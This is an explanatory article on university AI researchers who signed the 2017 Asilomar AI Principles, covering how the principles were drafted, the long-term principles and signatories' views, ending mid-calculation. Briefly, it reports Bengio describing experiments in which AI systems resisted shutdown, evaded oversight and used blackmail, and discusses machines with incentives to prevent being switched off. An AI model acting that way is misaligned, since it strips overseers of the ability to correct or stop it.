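# University researchers who signed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

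## How the Principles were written and what a signature meant

The Asilomar AI Principles ("the Principles") are 23 statements on artificial intelligence (AI) research, ethics and long-term risk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, published them in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar, California, and invited researchers and the public to sign. Thousands did, including the university AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Bart Selman and Francesca Rossi. Five of the statements concern AI's long-term prospects, including superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether a signature shows what the signer thought about those five depends on how FLI developed the text and what it asked people to sign.

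### The conference and its forerunner

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 by a group that included the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. Its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter, which FLI published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a goal that almost any computer scientist could share. The letter contains nothing about superintelligence or human extinction.

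FLI wanted the second conference to produce principles that researchers, industry leaders and laypeople could agree on. In the *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), Tegmark, FLI's president, called the 2015 letter vague and wrote that the Principles had "real teeth" because they mention superintelligence, existential risk and recursive self-improvement. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and each improvement speeds the next.

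The conference, officially Beneficial AI 2017, ran from 5 to 8 January, straight after a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants. According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), Friday's sessions dealt mainly with economics, Saturday morning's with human-level AI, Saturday afternoon's with superintelligence and Sunday's with law, policy and ethics. Russell, Rossi and Selman sat on the seven-member scientific organising committee. The sponsors included Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

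FLI's annual report puts attendance at 146. *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) puts it at over 200, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critique of the Principles, at over 1,000. The lowest figure is the most credible, because the names Conn lists under the group photograph, plus those of the people who missed it, total fewer than 160, including organisers.

### From a long list to 23 principles

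The Future of Life Institute described the drafting in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), a post it later revised. The organisers began with existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees, who proposed improvements and further principles, and rewrote the draft in response.

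At Asilomar, small breakout groups worked through the new draft and came back with additional principles, better wordings of existing ones and, in several cases, rival versions of the same principle. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a post by an attendee who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a lunch session at which people discussed the wording and which principles they supported. He dismissed most of the drafts as "generic platitudes". His own table, moderated by a Harvard philosophy professor, reasoned its way to an answer that seemed obvious in hindsight. Friends at other tables told him of reactions ranging from eye-rolling to strong emotional investment, and by one report some tables did "everything short of come to blows".

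Finally, FLI surveyed all attendees on every version of every principle. It kept 23, each with the support of at least 90% of participants.

The 90% rule covered only people at the conference. FLI did not ask the thousands who signed afterwards about individual principles. The rule also applied to each principle separately. If all 146 attendees answered the survey, a principle could pass with 14 of them withholding support. Up to 70 people, nearly half the conference, could therefore each have rejected one of the five long-term principles without any of the five failing. Across all 23 principles, it is arithmetically possible that nobody supported the whole set. The dissenters probably overlapped a good deal, so the true numbers would be less extreme, but the 90% rule does not show how many attendees accepted every principle.

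FLI had also chosen the voters, since the conference was by invitation, and many of those present held FLI grants. But the blogger who wrote Slate Star Codex noticed prominent AI researchers there who were publicly sceptical about superintelligence, which makes the vote harder to dismiss as the view of a like-minded group. He was less sure how deep the agreement went. He thought the event had persuaded everyone that everyone else valued research on AI goal alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

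A 90% bar favours wording that people with opposed expectations can accept. Aguirre was content with that. The first principle calls for "beneficial intelligence" instead of "undirected intelligence", and he told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". Blue and Hogan consider this looseness a defect. They point out that undirected intelligence might still be beneficial, and that people can do harm with a system they fully control. Because the wording is loose, two people could sign the same sentence and mean rather different things by it.

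### What the long-term principles say

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall into three groups. Numbers 1 to 5, "Research Issues", cover the aims and funding of research and cooperation between developers. Numbers 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", cover topics including safety, privacy, shared prosperity, human control and an arms race in autonomous weapons. Numbers 19 to 23, "Longer-term Issues", are called the long-term principles below.

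**Principle 19, Capability Caution.** The signatory agrees to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because no consensus exists. The principle makes no forecast, so a researcher who expects human-level AI within a decade can accept it, and so can one who doubts that it will arrive this century, as long as the second does not plan as if that were certain. The principle has no matching warning against assuming that capabilities will be very high. Gizmodo described it as a warning never to underestimate "the power of artificial superintelligence", which goes further than the text, because a signatory need not believe that superintelligence is coming.

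**Principle 20, Importance.** Signatories agreed that advanced AI "could" bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and that people should plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". The principle gives no date or probability, and the change could be for better or worse. Readers must decide for themselves how much care is commensurate, and FLI's own view became more demanding over time. Blue and Hogan recount that FLI quoted this principle in its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which people who signed in 2017 had not agreed to.

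**Principle 21 (Risks)** requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact" for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". In decision theory, the expected impact of a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose one signatory thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, and another thinks the chance is one in ten. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 for the first and 800 million for the second. Both can sign because they agree that existential risk should be assessed, although the second has reason to want far more effort. Someone who considers existential risk from AI a fantasy could technically sign too, by setting its probability at zero, but it would be odd for them to endorse the principle's emphasis on such risks.

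**Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement.** The signatory accepts "strict safety and control measures" for, but not a ban on, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The principle does not specify the measures or who should impose them, and the word "designed" leaves it unclear how to treat a system that acquires the ability without its makers intending it. A signatory does not have to think rapid self-improvement is likely, since the rule applies only if someone builds a system that could start it.

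Under Principle 23 (Common Good), developers should build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not just one country or company. The principle sets these conditions without forbidding development, and it leaves open which ideals count as widely shared, who would judge, and whether superintelligence is possible. Someone who opposes any such project could sign, believing that nobody will ever meet the conditions, and so could the head of a company trying to build superintelligence. Unlike the Principles, FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until development has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

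Of the long-term principles, 21, on existential risk, and 22, on self-improving systems, have the firmest wording. They use "must", which otherwise occurs only in principle 13, on liberty and privacy. Principles 19, 20 and 23 use "should", as most of the document does.

Blue and Hogan argue that the whole document assumes AI will become superintelligent. The wording of the five long-term principles does not support this, because each is a conditional or a statement about what might happen. The preamble supports their argument better, since in it FLI declares that AI's continued development under the Principles "will offer amazing opportunities" for decades and centuries. Everyone who signed also put their names to that forecast, though it concerns benefits rather than superintelligence.

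### Signing and counting

FLI presents the Principles as an open letter, and a signature shows support for the letter as a whole. The form had no way to decline a single principle, so a researcher with doubts about principle 22, for example, had to sign anyway or stay off the list. Someone who stayed off might have agreed with nearly everything. Attending the conference did not count as signing. Some participants do not appear among the signatories that FLI displayed, and most signatories did not attend.

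Signing the Principles created no enforceable obligation. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the Principles would serve as "material for vigorous discussion" and as "aspirational goals". An earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1975, had brought together about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. Their recommendations fed into the safety guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health attached to its research funding in 1976, whereas the 2017 Principles had no funding agency behind them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the 2017 meeting, told Gizmodo that norms can shape behaviour without legal penalties. He gave the example of the United States, which had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but in his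 view abided by it.

Signatures came quickly. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER 2017) reported on 31 January 2017 that over 1,500 people had signed. An early Gizmodo report gave nearly 2,300, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. By August 2018 the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed 1,273 researchers and 2,541 others, or 3,814 in all. FLI had printed the same number of researchers in its annual report that February, so it may not have been updating the figure continuously. In November 2026 the top of FLI's page showed a total of 5,720, made up of 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, while a sentence further down still gave an old count of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others.

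About a third of the signatories count as AI or robotics researchers. That category includes both university staff and employees of companies such as DeepMind, so none of these totals is the number of academics who signed.

The same page is dated 11 August 2017, which has misled some readers about when the Principles appeared. CSER's report shows they were public by the end of January. The date is probably when FLI created or moved the web page. Similarly, FLI's page for the Puerto Rico letter is dated 28 October 2015, although Galef (2015) announced the letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January of that year.

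The main evidence for which academics signed is the selection of signatories that FLI displayed in August 2018 ("the 2018 list"). A name on the list is good evidence that the person had signed by then, but FLI showed only some signatories, so someone missing from it may still have signed. Signatories stated their own posts, which may have been out of date by 2018. Some names appear twice, so counting the entries would give too high a total. FLI also put some academics under "other endorsers" instead of "AI/Robotics researchers", so the researchers' column alone leaves them out.

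The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now says that it checks the signatures it publishes by verifying email addresses, filtering out spam and duplicates, and having a staff member review each entry. Those checks concern who signed. Better evidence of what a signatory thought of a particular principle comes from a series of interviews that FLI began in early 2017, in which it asked researchers, including Bengio and Rossi, about the Principles one at a time.

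## Russell, Bengio, Selman and Rossi

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Bart Selman and Francesca Rossi attended the Asilomar conference and signed the Principles. Russell, Selman and Rossi also helped to organise the conference as members of its scientific committee. The other members were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and Tegmark.

Bengio, Selman and Rossi gave their opinions on some of the individual principles in interviews with Ariel Conn of FLI in the first weeks of 2017. Russell seems not to have given a similar interview. None of the interviews covers Principle 22, on self-improving systems, or Principle 23, on the purposes that superintelligence should serve, and none of the four is known to have commented on the wording of either.

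### Stuart Russell

In January 2017 Russell was a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and director of its Center for Intelligent Systems. He and Norvig had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. At Asilomar he spoke about value learning at the workshop for grant holders, then about provably beneficial AI on the opening morning of the conference.

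Russell argued, including in print around that time, that the usual way of building AI is flawed. A designer gives a machine a fixed objective to pursue. But people are bad at writing down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out, and a more capable machine can do more damage to whatever is missing. The machine also has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it cannot achieve its objective when it is off. Russell proposed that designers instead build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. He hoped to prove mathematically that people could expect to be better off with such a machine than without it.

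*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, explains why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it announces its plan and waits, an owner who knows what she wants will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, the expected value of max(U, 0) is never lower than the expected value of U or than zero. The robot's incentive to wait disappears if it is certain that the action is good, and weakens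 if the owner often makes mistakes.

This work is most relevant to Principle 10, Value Alignment, which calls for highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values". Russell's programme is one attempt to provide that assurance. It does not require anyone to write out human values in advance, which is perhaps its main attraction. Selman thought Russell was probably the first researcher to bring the alignment problem to the field's attention.

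There is only indirect evidence of Russell's opinion of the long-term principles. Two months before the conference, he and Allan Dafoe had defended concern about existential risk in a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, which fits well with Principle 21. He also took part in the Saturday afternoon session "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", where, according to Conn's programme, he and Selman sat on a nine-member panel with Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ray Kurzweil of Google, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, and the writer Sam Harris. The panellists discussed what would probably happen if people built human-level AI, and what they would like to happen. Russell's participation shows that he took the subject seriously, but not that he agreed with everything FLI later published about it.

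### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio headed the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) and was a professor of computer science and operations research at the University of Montreal. He was well known for his work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but he agreed with Conn's suggestion that he had not thought much about AI safety before the conference. He gave a talk on Friday and joined Saturday morning's panel on human-level AI, but not the panel on superintelligence.

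Bengio signed in good part because he saw value in a joint statement, as Conn reported in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017). He thought that the media and decision-makers misunderstood the researchers' position, and that researchers had some authority and should use it. Overall the Principles were "quite aligned" with his thinking, but he signed "even if I didn't agree with all the wordings". He considered the word "assured" in Principle 10 too strong, because people have many innate values that a machine may be unable to learn from data and that philosophers may be unable to find by introspection. He would have preferred something like "we'll do our best". He also worried that strictly requiring explanations of AI decisions could end up keeping machine learning out of public services altogether.

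Conn did not ask Bengio about any of the long-term principles. Of the principles they did discuss, he spoke with most feeling about Principle 15, Shared Prosperity, which he treated as a matter of safety as well as justice. He thought most speakers at Asilomar, including Russell, had concentrated on AI that fails to do what its makers meant. He was at least as worried about people who use AI irresponsibly or for personal gain. He argued that such misuse is more likely in a violent and unequal society, so spreading wealth more evenly would make AI safer.

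By 2026 he was spending much of his time on the first problem too. Digital Watch Observatory's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) records a panel at Davos that January, where Bengio described experiments in which AI systems resisted being shut down, tried to evade oversight and were willing to use blackmail. He had founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls "scientist AI", a neural network that would be trained to make honest predictions instead of imitating people. Like the laws of physics, it would yield predictions regardless of whom they help. It could then act as a guardrail for less trustworthy AI agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause a given harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high.

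The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, pointed out that someone must still choose the threshold, and that some harm would get through. Bengio accepted this and compared the choice to the safety standard for a nuclear plant, where the tolerable probability is tiny because an accident would be so severe. He said that society should set the threshold. His reasoning is close to the expected-impact reasoning of Principle 21.

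He had also become more ambitious about what safety research could achieve. In 2017 he had found "assured" too strong, but he was now looking for training methods with "guarantees that the system will be honest in a probabilistic sense". The two positions are compatible, since honesty is a narrower target than alignment with all human values and a probabilistic guarantee allows for some failures.

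Bengio distrusted commercial AI before he began working on catastrophic risk. In the 2017 interview he complained that industry had steered research towards better phones, search engines and advertising, and he wanted more work on poverty and the environment. The interview gives no evidence that he signed the Principles because of their passages on existential risk, though readers who know his later public warnings about AI might assume so.

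### Bart Selman

Selman, a professor of computer science at Cornell University, had taken part in debates about long-term AI for much longer. He and Horvitz had co-chaired a panel on long-term AI futures for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. That panel also met at Asilomar, in February 2009, and its members were mostly sceptical about an "intelligence explosion" driven by recursive self-improvement. At the 2017 workshop, Selman joined a discussion of whether such self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. He had therefore thought about the subject of Principle 22, although his interview does not cover it.

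*Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017) covers the other principles on capabilities and risk. Selman recalled that most of the drafts had sounded very reasonable at the lunchtime discussions, though a few needed changes. He said he signed because AI, which he had always seen as a fairly academic subject, was rapidly beginning to affect society, and researchers and companies needed guidelines.

He called Principle 19, which warns against assuming upper limits to AI, "completely reasonable", but he thought it equally incorrect to assume that researchers will reach superhuman AI, which FLI's principle does not warn against. Exciting progress in the field had stalled before, so he thought nobody should plan as though they knew whether the recent advances would continue.

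Selman agreed with Principle 20, on the importance of advanced AI. He wanted some group of scientists to study it but did not expect everyone to worry about it, since society also faces other large problems, such as climate change and inequality. When Conn asked about the next few years, he described the dangers of "dumb AI". A self-driving car, for example, does not understand that it is driving. A pedestrian may assume that the car has seen her and will brake at the last moment, when its vision system has not detected her. Selman expected this kind of risk to fade as machines became smarter.

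His comments on Principle 21 are the clearest that any of the four made about existential risk in 2017. He said that researchers disagreed about the size of the risk, but that he was "quite certain it's not zero" and that the impact could be very high. He argued that even a small probability of a very serious outcome deserves attention, including when the systems in question are far off and may never be built. He again limited this conclusion, saying that "not everybody, but the subcommunity should" take the problem seriously.

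This argument does not depend on a forecast, so people with very different expectations can easily accept it. A probability above zero justifies some effort but does not determine how much, and the same reasoning would apply to any remote catastrophe. Deciding whether ten researchers or ten thousand should work on the problem would require at least a rough estimate of the probability and of how much the research would reduce it. Selman gave neither estimate, and the principle does not require them.

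Four years later, when he was president of AAAI, Selman guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, was 20 to 25 years away, though he stressed that he could not be certain. Speaking on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he said he thought AGI was almost inevitable. He doubted that a superintelligence would surpass people at everything. He expected it to be far better at mathematics, but thought it might offer no especially clever solution to income inequality, which is difficult to address partly because people want different things.

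Selman was still cautious about existential risk. He said that people should be aware of the danger of runaway systems that nobody properly controls, but he expected practical threats, such as AI that breaks into computer networks, to come sooner and get most of the attention. He was more emphatic about alignment, and gave an example from his own research. His group had trained a neural network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. The network solved puzzles that needed 1,500 to 2,000 pushes, when earlier planning programs could manage only about 100. Yet it never learned the general rule that a box pushed into a corner is stuck, which a human player learns within a minute. It avoided only the particular corners where it had already seen this happen. Selman reasoned that a system's good performance is therefore weak evidence that it has learned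 what people care about. He feared that companies would neglect this problem because their commercially valuable systems would work so well.

At the same time, Selman thought the risks of AI received too much attention compared with its benefits, and he saw correcting this in Washington as part of AAAI's job. He still has both concerns. In *The State of AI* (Selman, 2024), slides he prepared for a panel of the US National Science Board in May 2024, he describes "an incredible acceleration of progress". In *Bart Selman*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile, he writes that nobody can fully understand AI's future path, so researchers need to devote resources to guarding against "potential existential risks".

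### Francesca Rossi

Rossi was a professor of computer science at the University of Padova in Italy, on leave to work as a research scientist at IBM. The conference programme also lists her as president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), although she held that post from 2013 to 2015. She gave a workshop talk on value learning and sat on the Sunday panel on AI and ethics.

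Rossi was impressed by how far people from different disciplines agreed. In *Francesca Rossi Interview* (Conn, 2017), she said that the ideas in the Principles already existed but nobody had written them down together, and that it was important to support those on which "basically everybody unanimously agreed". That slightly overstates the vote, since FLI's threshold was 90%.

Principle 19, which is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities, is the only long-term principle on which Rossi commented. She said that she favoured AI that augments human intelligence over AI that replaces it, and that she saw no upper limit to what people and machines could achieve together. This is itself a rather strong assumption, though about how much AI can help people. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) printed her remarks alongside those of her IBM colleague Guruduth Banavar,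 who also feared that assuming limits would hold back useful technology. Conn's introduction gives FLI's quite different reason for supporting the principle, which is the need to plan for AI of any capability, including AI "more intelligent than we can imagine".

Rossi called Principle 10, which covers the alignment of highly autonomous systems, "the one closest to my heart" and wanted to widen it. She thought that alignment matters just as much when a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor uses an AI system to help choose a treatment, because the two can work as a team only if the doctor is sure that the system shares her values. When Conn passed on a remark by the Australian researcher Toby Walsh that alignment was already a problem with existing systems, Rossi agreed completely. She said researchers should solve it as soon as possible for the sake of the systems that doctors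 and other professionals were already using, not because they expected "some sort of superintelligence". She did not say that superintelligence was impossible or that Principles 20 to 23 were wrong, but superintelligence evidently played little part in her reasons for signing.

Her later public work takes the same position. She became IBM's global leader for AI ethics and, in 2022, president of AAAI. In April 2023, two weeks after FLI's call for a pause in AI training, she and 18 other current, former and incoming presidents signed an open letter that AAAI published. They listed concerns about AI including errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, but did not mention human extinction. They asked for more safety research and for governments to "insightfully regulate applications", but did not ask for a pause.

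Rossi also led AAAI's *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), a report that covered 17 topics and surveyed 475 respondents, most of them academics. About three quarters thought scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until researchers could fully control such systems. These opinions are not necessarily Rossi's, but they show how much of the field she represented would have resisted the prohibition that FLI proposed later that year.

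### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Three later open letters called for more than the Principles did. Russell and Bengio signed all of them.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Selman | Signed | Signed | Not among the names publicised at the launch |
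| Rossi | Not among the prominent signatories listed | Not among the signatories displayed | Not among the names publicised at the launch |

The blanks in Rossi's row are weaker evidence than the signatures, because all three lists include only some of the signatories. Her signature on the AAAI letter makes it more plausible that she chose to stay off the first two lists. Selman signed both the AAAI letter and the call for a pause, so the field did not split cleanly between the two letters.

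The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for the six-month pause to cover all systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It quoted Principle 20 and added that "this level of planning and management is not happening", a judgement about developers that is not in the principle.

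The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is closest to Principle 21, but is much less flexible. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could accept Principle 21, but would find it hard to rank AI with nuclear war. Selman's signature in 2023 therefore suggests that his view had shifted since 2017, when he wanted a subcommunity of researchers to work on the problem.

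The third letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, appeared in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 2026, but Fortune (2025) covered the launch on 22 October 2025 and named Bengio and Russell among the signatories.

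Principle 23 also sets conditions on superintelligence, but they concern the project's purpose. A company that sincerely believes its work will serve shared ideals and benefit everyone can start immediately without breaking the principle. Under the 2025 statement, the same company must wait, whatever its intentions, until the public supports the project and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Conversely, a government with a safe design and public support could meet both conditions of the 2025 statement and still violate Principle 23 by using superintelligence for its own country's advantage. A person could reasonably support both texts, but signing the Asilomar Principles in 2017 did not commit anyone to the 2025 statement.

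Russell played down the difference between a prohibition and ordinary regulation. In a comment that Hardin quotes, he described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. This is a fair description of the first condition, which resembles the "strict safety and control measures" of Principle 22. It leaves out the second condition, public support, which is not a safety measure. A superintelligence that every expert considered safe would remain prohibited if the public did not want it.

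Bengio addressed both conditions in his comment, writing that researchers must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people" and that the public needs a much stronger say. He presented the research as a way "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so even he was not asking for a permanent ban.

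## Other academic signatories and their reservations

Academics from most branches of AI research signed the Principles. The table gives fourteen of them.

| Signatory | Post in 2017 | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Kaelbling | Professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Robotics and planning under uncertainty |
| Peter Stone | Professor, University of Texas at Austin | Robotics and systems of many agents |
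| Andrew Barto | Professor emeritus, University of Massachusetts Amherst | Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) |
| Michael Jordan | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Statistics and machine learning |
| Joseph Halpern | Professor, Cornell University | Reasoning about knowledge and uncertainty |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Director, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Germany | Machine learning and causal inference |
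| Percy Liang | Assistant professor, Stanford University | Language processing |
| Yann LeCun | Professor, New York University; director of AI research, Facebook | Deep learning |
| Toby Walsh | Professor, University of New South Wales, Australia | Algorithmic decision theory |
| Dan Weld | Professor, University of Washington | Automated planning and information extraction |
| Stefano Ermon | Assistant professor, Stanford University | Probabilistic machine learning |
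| Anca Dragan | Assistant professor, University of California, Berkeley | Human–robot interaction |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Associate professor, University of Louisville | AI safety and computer security |
| Patrick Lin | Associate professor of philosophy, California Polytechnic State University | Ethics of technology |

The fourteen vary more by subfield than by country. Twelve worked in the United States, although well-known names are a poor guide to where the other signatories lived. Some signed early, and 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* named LeCun and Kaelbling as signatories in February 2017. The 2018 list gives Lin's institution as Stanford, but his professorship was at California Polytechnic.

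Lin thought the variety made agreement harder. He said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that there was no AI community, only a "Frankenstein-stitching together" of programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others who share no required training or licence. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes his remark to Gizmodo that the conference was trying to set standards in "a field that has no cohesive identity".

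The last six people in the table discussed individual principles with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2017. All six had been at Asilomar, so they had probably thought harder about the text than most signatories. Their enthusiasm varied. Weld was "a little bit torn", according to FLI's *Dan Weld Interview*, because he disliked the wording of many principles and thought some mattered far more than others. He signed because he agreed with their spirit. Walsh thought there were too many principles and that several applied to all of science (*Toby Walsh Interview*, Conn, 2017). Ermon was happier, saying in *Stefano Ermon Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the document seemed balanced and that his signature might bring the problem "slightly more attention".

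### Principle 19: limits on AI capabilities

Yampolskiy supported Principle 19, which warns against assuming upper limits to AI, with an analogy from cryptography. Cipher designers assume that an attacker knows how the cipher works and will exploit any weakness. A cipher that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones. Yampolskiy wanted safety researchers to likewise assume that AI "will become maximally capable" (*Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, Conn, 2017). If they were wrong, he reasoned, people would still be in great shape.

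That depends on how much money and time the preparation takes. A longer encryption key takes little of either, but preparing for the most capable AI imaginable could require a great deal of money or delay useful systems. Cryptographers also normally set a limit on the attacker's computing power and design for it. It is much less clear what a defence against "maximally capable" AI should be able to withstand.

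Yampolskiy doubted that any defence would work. He expected people to "lose all control" over superintelligent systems, and he was sceptical that anyone could create beneficial AI, except for narrow tasks in the short term. He signed anyway, to show that leaders in the field took the problems seriously.

Ermon stayed closer to the text. He pointed out that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, and concluded that researchers should not assume they know what AI will be unable to do. His argument supports humility about all forecasts, including those of very powerful AI. Yampolskiy's rule goes further than the principle by specifying which outcome planners should assume.

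Weld agreed with Principle 19 too, since as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman general intelligence was coming "very soon". Several people he met at the workshop believed this, and he considered it a distraction. He was more worried about unemployment, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans, than about a system deciding to do so on its own.

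The principle contains no date, so Weld was objecting to an implication. The inference was reasonable, since people do not usually formally warn against an error unless they think others are making it. The Future of Life Institute printed Weld's remarks, including his complaint, in the post that introduced the Principles.

### Principle 20: the importance of advanced AI

Walsh began his answer to Principle 20, on planning for the profound change that advanced AI could bring, with "Yes", then observed that "advanced AI" could be replaced with any technology that changes society, such as the steam engine. He thought people had already failed to plan properly for fire, the internet and social media. Weld made the same complaint about many of the principles, and suggested biotechnology or pesticides as substitutes. He feared that naming AI made it sound more worrying than other technologies,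 which he thought was untrue for many of the principles.

Walsh accepted that a statement can be true of AI even if it also fits many other technologies. Once people see that AI is groundbreaking, he said, everything that should apply to a groundbreaking technology should apply to it. His objection was that Principle 20 gives AI researchers no specific instructions. He preferred to draw these from present-day failures, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced racist and sexist messages, and criminal sentencing software that he said discriminated against black people. He regarded both as failures of value alignment in "stupid AI", and hoped that solutions for simple systems would later become components of solutions for more intelligent ones.

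Kay Firth-Butterfield, an adjunct professor of law at the University of Texas, also said in the Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview* that AI would bring profound change "even before it is 'advanced'". Ermon agreed, though he warned that such change is hard to plan for. Yampolskiy thought it "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI. If he meant this literally, he was asking for more than the principle requires, since "commensurate" care implies that some amount would be enough.

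Dragan questioned whether researchers had defined AI correctly. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), she traced the problem Russell had raised of badly specified objectives to the usual definition of an AI agent as a system that maximises expected utility. This definition relies on somebody writing down the right utility function, which assigns a score to each possible outcome, and even experts find that very hard. Making the system better at optimising does not correct a badly specified function.

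Dragan gave the example of a robot whose designers might require it to turn off whenever someone tells it to. A sufficiently intelligent robot could comply by preventing anyone from giving the order. Her remedy was to build agents that are uncertain about their objective, an approach she had developed with Russell and others at Berkeley.

Dragan saw the same difficulty in the Principles. Some "seemed great on the surface", but she worried about turning them into policy because lawmakers, like people who design utility functions, cannot foresee every situation, and a law may not do what they intended. She signed to support more careful thinking about AI's effects on society, so her signature is weak evidence that she wanted legislation based on the text.

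### Principle 21: catastrophic and existential risks

Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation for AI risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Weld was happy to endorse it, but he was again uneasy about an implication, that AI had a significant probability of threatening human existence. He did not think people should spend much time on that possibility, although he was glad that some researchers were studying it.

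Weld thought the more immediate danger was a narrow system in control of something important. His example was Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated system, he said, lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The system was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but AlphaGo could only place stones on a board. In Weld's view, the immediate risk depends less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy, meaning how much power it has to act and how its designers have constrained its behaviour.

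The Knight Capital case is good evidence that an unintelligent system can do great damage before anyone stops it. It is weaker evidence that such a system could cause a catastrophe, since the loss fell mainly on one firm and its investors. It also does not show that intelligence is unimportant. A more intelligent system might find ways around constraints that would stop a simple one, as Dragan's robot does. Weld partly acknowledged this when he said that specifying the constraints was extremely hard and led to deep questions about alignment.

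Lin accepted Principle 21 in general but objected to the word "commensurate". He asked whether it referred to the probability of a disaster, the amount of damage or the expected utility, and pointed out that these could lead to different conclusions. The principle's phrase "expected impact" suggests expected utility, which Lin distrusted most, so clearer wording would not have removed his objection.

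He imagined a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. He did not carry out the calculation, but it is simple. With a world population of 7.5 billion, the expected number of deaths is

0.00000001 × 7,500,000,000 = 75.

This would justify some precautions, perhaps about as many as the risk of a single bad plane crash. Now suppose that extinction would also prevent the lives of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, an assumed figure for a long human future. The expected loss becomes

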